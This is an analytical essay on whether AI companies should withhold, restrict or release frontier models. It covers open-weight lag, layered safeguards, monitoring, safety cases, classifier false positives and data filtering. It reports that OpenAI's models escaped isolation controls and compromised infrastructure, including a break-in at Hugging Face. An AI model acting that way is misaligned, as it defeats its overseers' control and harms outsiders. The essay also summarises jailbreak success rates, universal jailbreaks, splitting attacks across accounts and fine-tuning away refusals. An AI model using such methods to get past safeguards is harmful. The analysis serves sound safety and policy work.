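Anthropic predicted in its June announcement that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI also wrote in its April action plan on cybersecurity that advanced cyber capability was unlikely to stay with a few leading American companies for long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made a jump in cyber ability in the same month as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

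An attacker can use a rival's closed model in place of a withheld one, but must get past that company's safeguards and may lose the account. An open-weight model is more useful because the attacker can run a private copy that nobody monitors or can withdraw. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore a better guide to how long withholding can limit misuse than the time rivals' closed models take.

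In July 2026, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, measured that delay for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compared open-weight models with closed models that had performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a technically minded beginner to work for an expert, and on simulated networks, including one in which a model must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

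On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. In the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

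AISI considers the result from the simulated networks the weaker evidence because it has fewer networks. It also cautions that the lag does not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a stronger Chinese model shortly before its planned open-weight release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model between GLM-5.2 and the best American models, which the institutes tested with outer safeguards switched off.

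| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Browser-engine flaws (of 41) for which the model gained full control | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

The institutes concluded from Kimi K3's one complete attack that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network could be harder to attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome on the browser flaws, which are closer to the work that made Mythos-class models alarming. An attacker who needed that ability in July could not have used Kimi K3 in place of the best American models. This is consistent with the estimated lag, since Kimi K3 appeared just over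 three months after Mythos Preview.

Safeguards did little to make either of the leading Chinese models less useful as a substitute. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work in the institutes' tests. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but that jailbreaks got past its safeguards in 98–100% of attempts. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

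The claim that substitutes are available is therefore well supported for much ordinary hacking. For the most advanced hacking, the evidence supports the claim only after a delay, once other models catch up. The evidence is much thinner for biology. AISI tested only cyber abilities and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Struppek and colleagues showed that people can get DeepSeek-V4-Pro to answer dangerous biological questions, but they did not measure how much its answers would help someone make a weapon, or how far the model trails the best closed models.

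### The danger of a model kept inside the company

When a company withholds a model from the public, its own staff can still use it. METR points out that, besides the risks of sabotage and theft, employees could misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons, and that secrecy keeps the public from learning what risks it faces.

*Beware delaying public deployment* adds an argument about power. The essay argues that if a company uses its newest model for AI research that produces a stronger model, the stronger model's goals will depend heavily on those of the model that helped to build it. If the first model was serving the wrong goals, or the interests of a few people at the company, a safety test before the later public release may come too late. Meanwhile, outside researchers and officials see only older models and underestimate how quickly AI is advancing.

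The essay argues that giving a few chosen partners access does not solve this, because a wider release does more to reveal a model's true abilities and make society aware of them. It even suggests that a company with a model that can nearly automate AI research should release it to the public before using it for that research internally.

The break-in at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal use of its models. OpenAI explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models had got around the controls meant to isolate them and had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, but OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities.

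This incident shows that a model can harm outsiders before its release, but a release would not have prevented it. The company would have run the same tests first. It also keeps using a model internally after release, so the risks of theft, sabotage and misuse by staff remain, and the public release adds the risk of misuse by customers. METR therefore recommends that companies test models earlier, secure their weights before building stronger ones, and avoid developing models that their protections cannot safely handle.

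Publication has a better chance of reducing secrecy and unequal power. However, a company can provide some of that benefit without a release by announcing what a model can do while withholding the model, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. Such an announcement informs people but does less to reduce the concentration of power, because they still cannot use the model.

*Beware delaying public deployment* advises against delaying a public release "unless you also slow down AI development and internal deployment". This is not a recommendation to release every model as soon as possible, since a company could accept the whole argument about internal use and respond by slowing both. The essay also concedes that public release lets rivals automate their own research or train on the model's outputs, and considers this plausibly the biggest disadvantage.

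### Defenders and restricted access

A model's usefulness to defenders is a reason to give some people access, but it does not always justify a general release. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 so that they could scan their own software. By June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

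The argument about defenders is therefore strong against withholding a model completely. It is weaker against restricted access, but still has some force because vetting leaves many people out. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software is less likely to get access early than a large technology company.

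But Anthropic also reports that finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty. The slow part is now verifying them, telling the people responsible and getting repairs into use. A general release would help more defenders find flaws and write repairs, but it would also let attackers find the same flaws before the repairs were in use. While repair is the bottleneck, defenders may gain more from extra time than from wider access to the model.

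Releasing a model probably helps defenders less in biology, and *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that refusals there can also block dangerous work with less harm to defenders. If so, the benefit to defenders gives a company less reason to offer dangerous biological help.

### What a few months are worth

Critics can accept that substitutes will arrive within months and still favour a delay. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. In October 2026, OpenAI called it "a defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced attack abilities spread. The companies that predict rapid spread therefore also give a reason to use the months before it.

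The value of those months depends on how quickly people fix the flaws they find. Suppose a model can find 10,000 serious flaws, and software makers fix 1,000 of them a month. If attackers get the model five months after defenders do, half the flaws are gone. If software makers fix only 50 a month, 9,750 remain for attackers to find. Anthropic's announcement gives the number of flaws its partners found, not the number they fixed, so the count does not show how much protection the delay provided.

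A long delay may also leave society less prepared for very strong models, because the public could go from weak models to very strong ones in a single step instead of through gradual releases. *Beware delaying public deployment* raises this as an objection, and concludes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term but has unclear effects over roughly one to five years.

Critics also dispute the assumption that rivals will release their models whatever one company does. In a simple example, three developers have similar models. The first release makes 90 units of harm a year possible, and each further release adds 5. Each developer expects the other two to go ahead, so it correctly calculates that its own release would add only 5 units. If each would accept 10 units of harm in return for a release, all three go ahead and the total harm is 100 units a year, none of which would have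 happened if all three had held back.

OpenAI's rival-release clause avoids part of this problem, because OpenAI can invoke it only after another developer has actually released a dangerous model. But the condition on overall risk then covers only the risk OpenAI would add. A company can meet that condition if it adds only a little to a large danger that several companies created together.

There is some evidence that developers respond to each other's caution as well as to each other's releases. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that some companies later introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that laboratories should start designing ways to coordinate before the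 US government gets involved. Companies justify releases by citing how closely rivals trail them, but a release can itself shorten that lag because rivals learn from the model's outputs. A developer that withholds its model may therefore gain more time than the measured lag suggests.

This answer works only for developers whose decisions depend on what others do. If one of the three in the example would release its model regardless, the other two can prevent only 10 of the 100 units by holding back. The effect of holding back then depends on how good the remaining developer's model is compared with theirs. In July 2026, the gap between models was still large for the hardest cyberattacks and much smaller for attacks on poorly defended networks.

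## The reply that layered safeguards still reduce harm

A developer can concede that it might have withheld the model and that some users will break the safeguards, but still defend the release by arguing that the safeguards stop so much misuse that little harm remains. In the earlier calculation, this means that s, the share of misuse that the safeguards stop, is high. Developers expect a high s because they use layered safeguards, which are several imperfect measures that an attacker must defeat together.

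Layered safeguards deter casual users, who often give up after a refusal. More determined users have to spend time and skill on jailbreaking that they could otherwise spend on an attack. Their failed attempts also leave records, so the developer may notice and close their accounts before they get all the help they need.

### How imperfect layers combine

Suppose a developer uses refusal training, a classifier that checks requests, and a classifier that checks answers. If each misses 20% of dangerous attempts and they fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of those attempts get past all three, or 8 in 1,000.

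The result is much worse if one technique defeats several layers. If every attempt that gets past the refusal training also gets past both classifiers, the classifiers add nothing and 200 attempts succeed. Suppose instead that only 100 of the 1,000 attempts use a universal jailbreak that defeats every layer, and that the layers fail independently on the other 900. To miss 20% overall, each layer must then miss 100 of those 900. About one of the 900 gets past all three layers, which brings the total to about 101, more than twelve times as many as with fully independent failures.

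A developer therefore learns little about the whole system by testing each layer alone. It can try to make the layers fail on different attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers models released that July, says the company trained the models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. The system still had shared weaknesses, since AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing before launch.

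An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has a 0.8% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. Layers that block a message but let the user carry on are weak protection against a person who needs only one answer. Layers work much better if the attacker needs many answers and loses the account when caught.

### Attackers who need many answers

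This is the basis of Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, first posted in January 2024. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that a company could limit catastrophic misuse even if its models were no harder to jailbreak than those of the time. It assumed that a small team of non-experts would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice to build a biological weapon. The team would therefore have to make hundreds or thousands of queries, and the company would have to catch only one of them.

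Under Redwood's plan, an AI company leaves biology data, especially on viruses and synthetic biology, out of its main model's training. People who need that knowledge use a separate service, which might cost five times as much and require a passport. Several monitoring models score each exchange. Some might receive only the request or only the answer, which makes it harder to find one trick that gets past them all. Human experts read the most suspicious exchanges, and the company bans anyone they catch and reports suspected bioterrorists to the FBI.

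Suppose the experts can read only one query in 1,000, and that at this level the monitors catch each of a skilled attacker's queries 5% of the time. The chance that the attacker makes 100 queries unnoticed is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the company has about a 99.4% chance of catching the attacker.

The protection is much weaker if the attacker needs fewer answers. By the same arithmetic, the company catches an attacker who makes 10 queries only 40% of the time. Redwood doubts that a handful of very good answers would help much with bioterrorism, but acknowledges that its argument may depend on this.

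The calculation is also based on the 100 queries being 100 independent chances to catch someone, but a jailbreak that gets past the monitors once may get past them every time. Redwood mainly hopes that nobody will develop such a jailbreak, because attackers who experiment on the real system will be banned before they learn what works.

For cybercrime, Redwood thought that less reliable monitoring might be enough. Thousands of people already hack for pay, so a model not vastly better than them adds harm mainly by making their work cheaper. A company might be able to keep the damage below $100 million just by keeping criminal queries below 100,000. This reasoning has become weaker as models have improved. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so one successful session could do more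 damage than Redwood's figures assume.

### From red-team hours to a release decision

Clymer and colleagues estimate harm from the effort needed to break safeguards. Their hypothetical developer has to show that its assistant adds less expected large-scale harm than a chosen threshold. The attackers in their safety case are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

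Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get the protected assistant to answer them, and the developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots requests answered against time spent getting past the safeguards.

Bans would interrupt this test, so the developer leaves the red-teamers' accounts open and adds time to their scores whenever it would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to evade the identity checks and open a new account.

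The developer then converts time into risk. Experts estimate how many people attempt an attack each year (a), how much damage a success would do (D), the chance of success after a given time (p(t)), and how long different attackers are willing to keep going (the distribution f(t)). The expected yearly harm is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over attackers with more and less patience. The safeguards change p(t). If an attacker makes Q requests a day with an unprotected assistant, and needs extra time E(r) to get r requests past the safeguards, then

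p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The attacker makes the same progress as before but reaches each stage later, and some attackers give up first.

In an invented example, ten people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people. Eight give up after two months and two after six. The work would take two months with an unprotected assistant, and the safeguards add four months. An attacker who persists for six months therefore gets only as far as one who gives up after two would have got without the safeguards.

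| Situation | Chance of success after two months | Chance of success after six months | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 18 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 180 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 1% | 36 |

The protected assistant adds 18 expected deaths a year to the 18 that would occur anyway. The developer may deploy it if T is 20 deaths a year, but not if T is 10.

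After the release, red-teamers keep looking for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets, where real attackers might find them. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, but checked it in a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly removes all protection. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass T, because attackers with full access still needed time to finish their work.

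The result depends heavily on attacks being slow. The safety case counts only attempts that take more than two weeks, and a month's delay would be too long if a jailbroken assistant let someone cause large-scale harm within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem, and they consider the case hard to make where a few requests can do significant damage.

The calculation also assumes that a new jailbreak does not change the number of attempts, but a published jailbreak could attract people who would never have tried to find one themselves. It assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes, that attackers ask the same questions with or without safeguards, and that the red-teamers are at least as capable as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of the assumptions behind their harm estimate are false, but argue that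 a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

Restricting the safety case to novices would be hard to defend for the strongest models of 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These attackers can spend more time and hire better jailbreakers than a novice with $30,000, so a safety case for Mythos 5 would need a separate estimate for them.

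### Claude Fable 5's safeguards

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a small group of vetted users with some of the safeguards lifted. At launch, Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed instead to make them so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

The safeguards include refusal training, access controls and later analysis of usage to find patterns of misuse, but the main addition was a new set of classifiers. For cybersecurity, a small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation. It passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. Other classifiers detect dangerous biology and chemistry, attempts to copy Fable's abilities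 into another model, and work on building rival frontier models.

In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked user gets an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and a notice of the switch. Software developers who build on Fable 5 get an error by default, but can turn on the same fallback. On cyber tasks, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 because the classifiers triggered so consistently, and concluded that Fable gave attackers no additional help. That conclusion holds only while the classifiers trigger, because a user who gets past them reaches the abilities of Mythos 5.

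Anthropic also makes the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the "safety margin", and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its account of the cyber classifiers, Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk work that security professionals also do, such as writing code to exploit a flaw, which they should block too.
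- Low-risk work that leans towards defence, such as scanning public systems. Anthropic would like to allow most of this but blocks a large share as part of the margin.
- Harmless work, such as debugging, which the classifiers sometimes block by mistake.

A classifier with a wide safety margin also blocks some harmless requests, so a jailbreak that barely gets past it gets the user only harmless help. To get help with an attack, the user has to disguise a request that looks much more dangerous. SC Media reported that in an internal test on mostly simple offensive tasks, an automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8.

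An attacker can also split the work among many sessions and accounts so that no single conversation looks alarming. To find such patterns, Anthropic required business customers to let it keep all their Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. It promised to log each time an employee viewed the data, to delete the data after the 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

### The cost to ordinary users

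Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate varied widely by subject. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

A small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model in launch week, though Fable 5 answered it normally by the time the article appeared.

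Anthropic has since relaxed the safeguards in several steps. The August update cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%, mainly for everyday health and school questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development. With the next version, described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, programmers could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards.

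A classifier can interrupt users less often without letting more misuse through if it better distinguishes a school question from weapons research, and Anthropic describes the biology update this way. In cybersecurity, interruptions fell partly because Anthropic now allows users of Fable 5.1 to search for software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. The company still kept a wide safety margin because the new model has greater cyber abilities.

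The data retention rule met more resistance. It led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their internal use of the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, and banks, law firms and healthcare providers had trouble reconciling it with privacy rules. Less than three months after the launch, Anthropic announced a replacement, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic's software scans the data for misuse, and the customer's staff review what it finds.

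Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention, an option that Anthropic has extended to Fable 5.2. Yet the company had argued that checking each interaction and then discarding the data was not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse. For these customers, it has therefore temporarily given up a layer of safeguards that it considered necessary. They are businesses using the model for their own internal work, which limits the risk, but Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen business credentials.

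OpenAI is trying to avoid the same conflict. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing a way to detect misuse across related interactions without keeping customers' data. If such systems work, monitoring will intrude less on users' privacy. If they do not, developers will still face commercial pressure to relax monitoring after release, and the safeguards that justified the release may not last.

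### Making misuse harder at scale

OpenAI describes the goal of its GPT-5.6 cyber safeguards as "making malicious use at scale harder" while still allowing everyday security work. It focuses on universal jailbreaks because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. OpenAI argues that if an attacker needs a separate jailbreak for each exchange, the model performs worse and the attacker needs exponentially more resources.

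That is true only if a failed exchange sets the attacker back. Suppose an attack takes 50 exchanges, and each has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. If a single block ends the attack, the attacker has about a 0.5% chance of finishing. If the attacker can rephrase and continue, the attack takes about 56 tries on average, only about six more than it would without safeguards.

Much of the protection therefore comes from what OpenAI does after it detects misuse. It can monitor the account more closely, restrict its access to cyber or biological help, or ban it. In a deliberately difficult test, its monitoring system recognised 94.8% of dangerous biology examples and 80.6% of dangerous cyber examples. Missing about a fifth of the cyber cases matters less if an attacker has to make many requests, loses the account after a few detections, and can't easily replace it.

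### When a reduction in harm is not enough

Critics can accept that layers reduce harm and still object to using an unprotected release as the comparison. Anthropic judged that its new biology safeguards significantly reduced the risk of novel weapons "relative to a deployment of Claude Fable 5 without these safeguards". But it later said that the alternative to launching with such broad safeguards was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved them. In the invented example above, releasing the model with safeguards leads to 80% fewer expected deaths than releasing it without them, but twice as many as not releasing it.

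Clymer and colleagues avoid this mistake by subtracting the risk that exists without the assistant. Their method still permits some added harm whenever T is above zero, which the developer has to justify by the benefits of the release.

Anthropic's broad biology block is a partial answer to the critics, because it withheld most of a dangerous ability while releasing the rest of the model. Under the assumptions of the earlier delay calculation, releasing a model two months early adds 2.5 units of harm if the safeguards stop 70% of misuse, but only about 0.4 if they stop 95%. A broad block can therefore replace some of the benefit of waiting, though it also refuses many harmless requests from honest biologists. Anthropic still rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low but higher than for any previous model. It also thought a determined state could have a significant chance of reaching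 the unprotected abilities, for example by stealing the weights, which classifiers would not prevent.

A high s is also less reassuring when one success would be a catastrophe. If 100,000 minor hacks would each cost $1,000, stopping 99% of them reduces the loss from $100 million to $1 million, which society can absorb. But suppose 20 people a year try to make a biological weapon that would kill a million people, and each has a 1% chance of success with the model's full help. Without safeguards, the expected toll is 200,000 deaths a year. If the company catches 99.4% of the attackers in time, the expected toll falls to about 1,200 deaths a year. The safeguards would prevent almost all of the expected deaths, but the release would still need very large benefits to justify those that remain.

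The remaining risk also depends heavily on rare, complete failures. If one of the 20 attackers has a jailbreak that the monitors never detect, that person accounts for 10,000 expected deaths, far more than the other 19 combined.

Redwood also considers the objection that with more than 200 attackers, one would probably evade detection by luck. At its 99.4% detection rate, the chance that at least one of 200 does so is about 70%. Redwood answers that the company should react to the attackers it catches. If the FBI has more than three open investigations into weapons attempts involving the model, the company should shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable. This would work well against attackers who escape by luck, since the company would catch many others first, but not against an attacker whose jailbreak defeats every monitor, because the company might get no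 warning.

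## The view that release should not depend on refusals at all

The arguments so far have compared releasing a model behind breakable safeguards with withholding it. Some researchers reject that choice and would have developers ask whether a model would still be acceptable without its refusals and classifiers. If not, the developer could remove the dangerous ability or give the model only to people it has checked. Others would put most of the effort to prevent misuse outside AI companies, at the points where an attacker needs a victim to open an email or a supplier to ship DNA.

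Refusals would still be useful under these proposals, but a jailbreak would no longer invalidate the reason for the release. The licensing effect is harder to remove, because a developer can also cite an unreliable filter or a lax vetting scheme to justify a release.

### Deciding as if the safeguards were already broken

Under the strictest version of this rule, a developer tests the model without safeguards and releases it only if it would do acceptably little harm in that state. The developer can add safeguards afterwards, but they don't affect the decision. In the earlier calculation, p0 then equals p1, so there is no licensing effect.

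Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, describe two tests that such a decision needs. The first uses a version of the model that refuses nothing, much like the one OpenAI's framework requires. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, so they may have to build this "helpful-only" version separately. The second test uses the model with its safeguards in place, and gives only a lower bound on the harm because attackers may find methods that the testers did not try. Together, the tests can produce four outcomes.

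| Bare model | Protected model | Conclusion about release |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses | Probably safe to offer online or as open weights |
| Not dangerous | Complies | May be safe, but later models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous | Refuses | May be safe to offer online with restrictions, but not as open weights |
| Dangerous | Complies | Not safe to offer in any form until the safeguards are stronger |

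Bowen and colleagues would therefore allow some releases that depend on refusals, namely those in the third row. The strict rule forbids them.

In early 2025, few companies published enough for an outsider to place a model in this table. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had reported both kinds of test for its model o1. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often it refused, and Google had reported only on the protected version of Gemini 1.5. A small demonstration in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* shows why both tests matter. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70–75% of questions about dangerous chemistry correctly. But when the researchers made dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

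Judging a model by its refusals also becomes more misleading as models improve. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3 models by retraining them on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They scored each model by multiplying its accuracy on dangerous biology questions by the share of dangerous requests it answered. The difference in score between the versions with and without safeguards grew with model size, because larger models were more accurate and the retraining made them answer dangerous requests.

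### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI had to apply something close to the strict rule in August 2025, when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Anyone could download and retrain the models, so OpenAI could not rely much on their refusals. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before the release whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models.

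To answer the first question, OpenAI's researchers attacked the model themselves. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, which left its general abilities intact. Then they made two specialised versions:

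- For biology, they trained the model to search the web and gave it expert material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find.
- For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions.

The biology version improved a great deal, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored below OpenAI's o3, which was below the High threshold, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. On outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 percentage points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. The hacking version barely improved. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time poorly and used tools clumsily. In simulated networks, every model tested scored zero without hints.

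OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area. On the second question, the company found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of biological risk. They listed several ways a real attacker might get further, such as using better supporting software or training the model more on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

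In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a "moving target", used its own framework and had no external oversight. SecureBio ran some of the tests, but OpenAI alone made the release decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

The objection about the moving target applies to OpenAI's second question. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology, and each developer considers that increase too small to matter. After ten releases, the score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warned of such a series of releases and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk, as OpenAI did in its first question.

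The licensing effect largely does not apply to the gpt-oss assessment, because OpenAI justified the release by arguing that the model was too weak to cross the threshold even with its refusals removed. The strongest models of 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 (the model underneath Fable 5), would fail the same test by their developers' own findings. A developer that followed the strict rule would have withheld both from the public, and would then face all the objections about rivals and defenders.

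### Removing the dangerous ability

A developer can avoid that outcome if it can make the bare model less dangerous. The usual method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns what refusal training would only hide.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of filtering. The researchers trained several small models from scratch on the same amount of text, which was filtered for some models and unfiltered for others. A program first searched for words linked to dangerous biology, and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks. A classifier then read the documents that contained several such words and decided which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. For their strictest filter, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document,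 including many harmless ones. This removed about 8% of the main training text.

The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general knowledge but no better than chance on the harder version of a test about dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of relevant scientific writing. The filtered models resisted this retraining for 10,000 steps, whereas an attacker can typically undo other protections within a few hundred.

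However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips. An attacker with the budget that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss could do far more. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones, and the test measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to plan or carry out an attack.

Filtering failed when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer, because the model could use it like any other text. They reduced this problem by adding "circuit breaking", further training that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. But no combination of protections withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage may not need much help from the model. That is less reassuring for a strong model, which could combine many passages that a novice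 would struggle to understand.

OpenAI had less success with a milder filter. For gpt-oss, it removed some harmful content and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction in biology text, and saw no clear effect on biology scores. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review of open-weight safeguards, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. They are less sure that it can limit a harmful ability closely tied to a useful one, as offensive hacking is to defensive cybersecurity.

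#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried filtering in that difficult area when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting better at hacking as training continued. This ability was unintended and came from security material in general training text and from security exercises in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the general programming exercises.

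It then measured the difference on an in-house test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
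| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The new model gained about 48 percentage points over Kimi K3. It would have gained about 57 if Moonshot had not filtered its training data, so the filter removed only a sixth of the improvement. A model can apparently learn most of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming. Moonshot also filtered only the later stages of training, so the model kept whatever it had learned about security before then.

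The small reduction lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from above that of DeepSeek's open-weight model to below it. This matters because Moonshot justified the release by comparing the model with others. It did not want open weights to extend the limits of cyber ability, and it noted that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But an attacker may get more use out of an open-weight model than out of a closed one with a higher score.

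If a developer treats filtering as the justification for release, the licensing effect therefore shifts from refusals to the filter. The earlier formula still applies, with s now meaning the share of harm that the filter prevents. If harm rose in proportion to the test score, Moonshot's filter would have prevented about a tenth of it. The filter would then have reduced total harm only if Moonshot was at least 90% as likely to publish the model without the filter as with it. That is plausible, since the company had already published Kimi K3 and faced a rival with a similar open-weight model. The same filter would have increased harm if it led a company to publish weights it would otherwise have withheld.

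Filtering still has an advantage over refusals. A developer can retrain the filtered model as an attacker would, measure what it can do, and base the release decision on the ability that remains. This removes the licensing effect to the extent that the tests are accurate, but a developer can still underestimate what a better-funded attacker could restore.

### Choosing who gets the model

Restricted access leaves the dangerous abilities in the model and limits who can use them. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it gave to the organisations in Project Glasswing, and later with Mythos 5.

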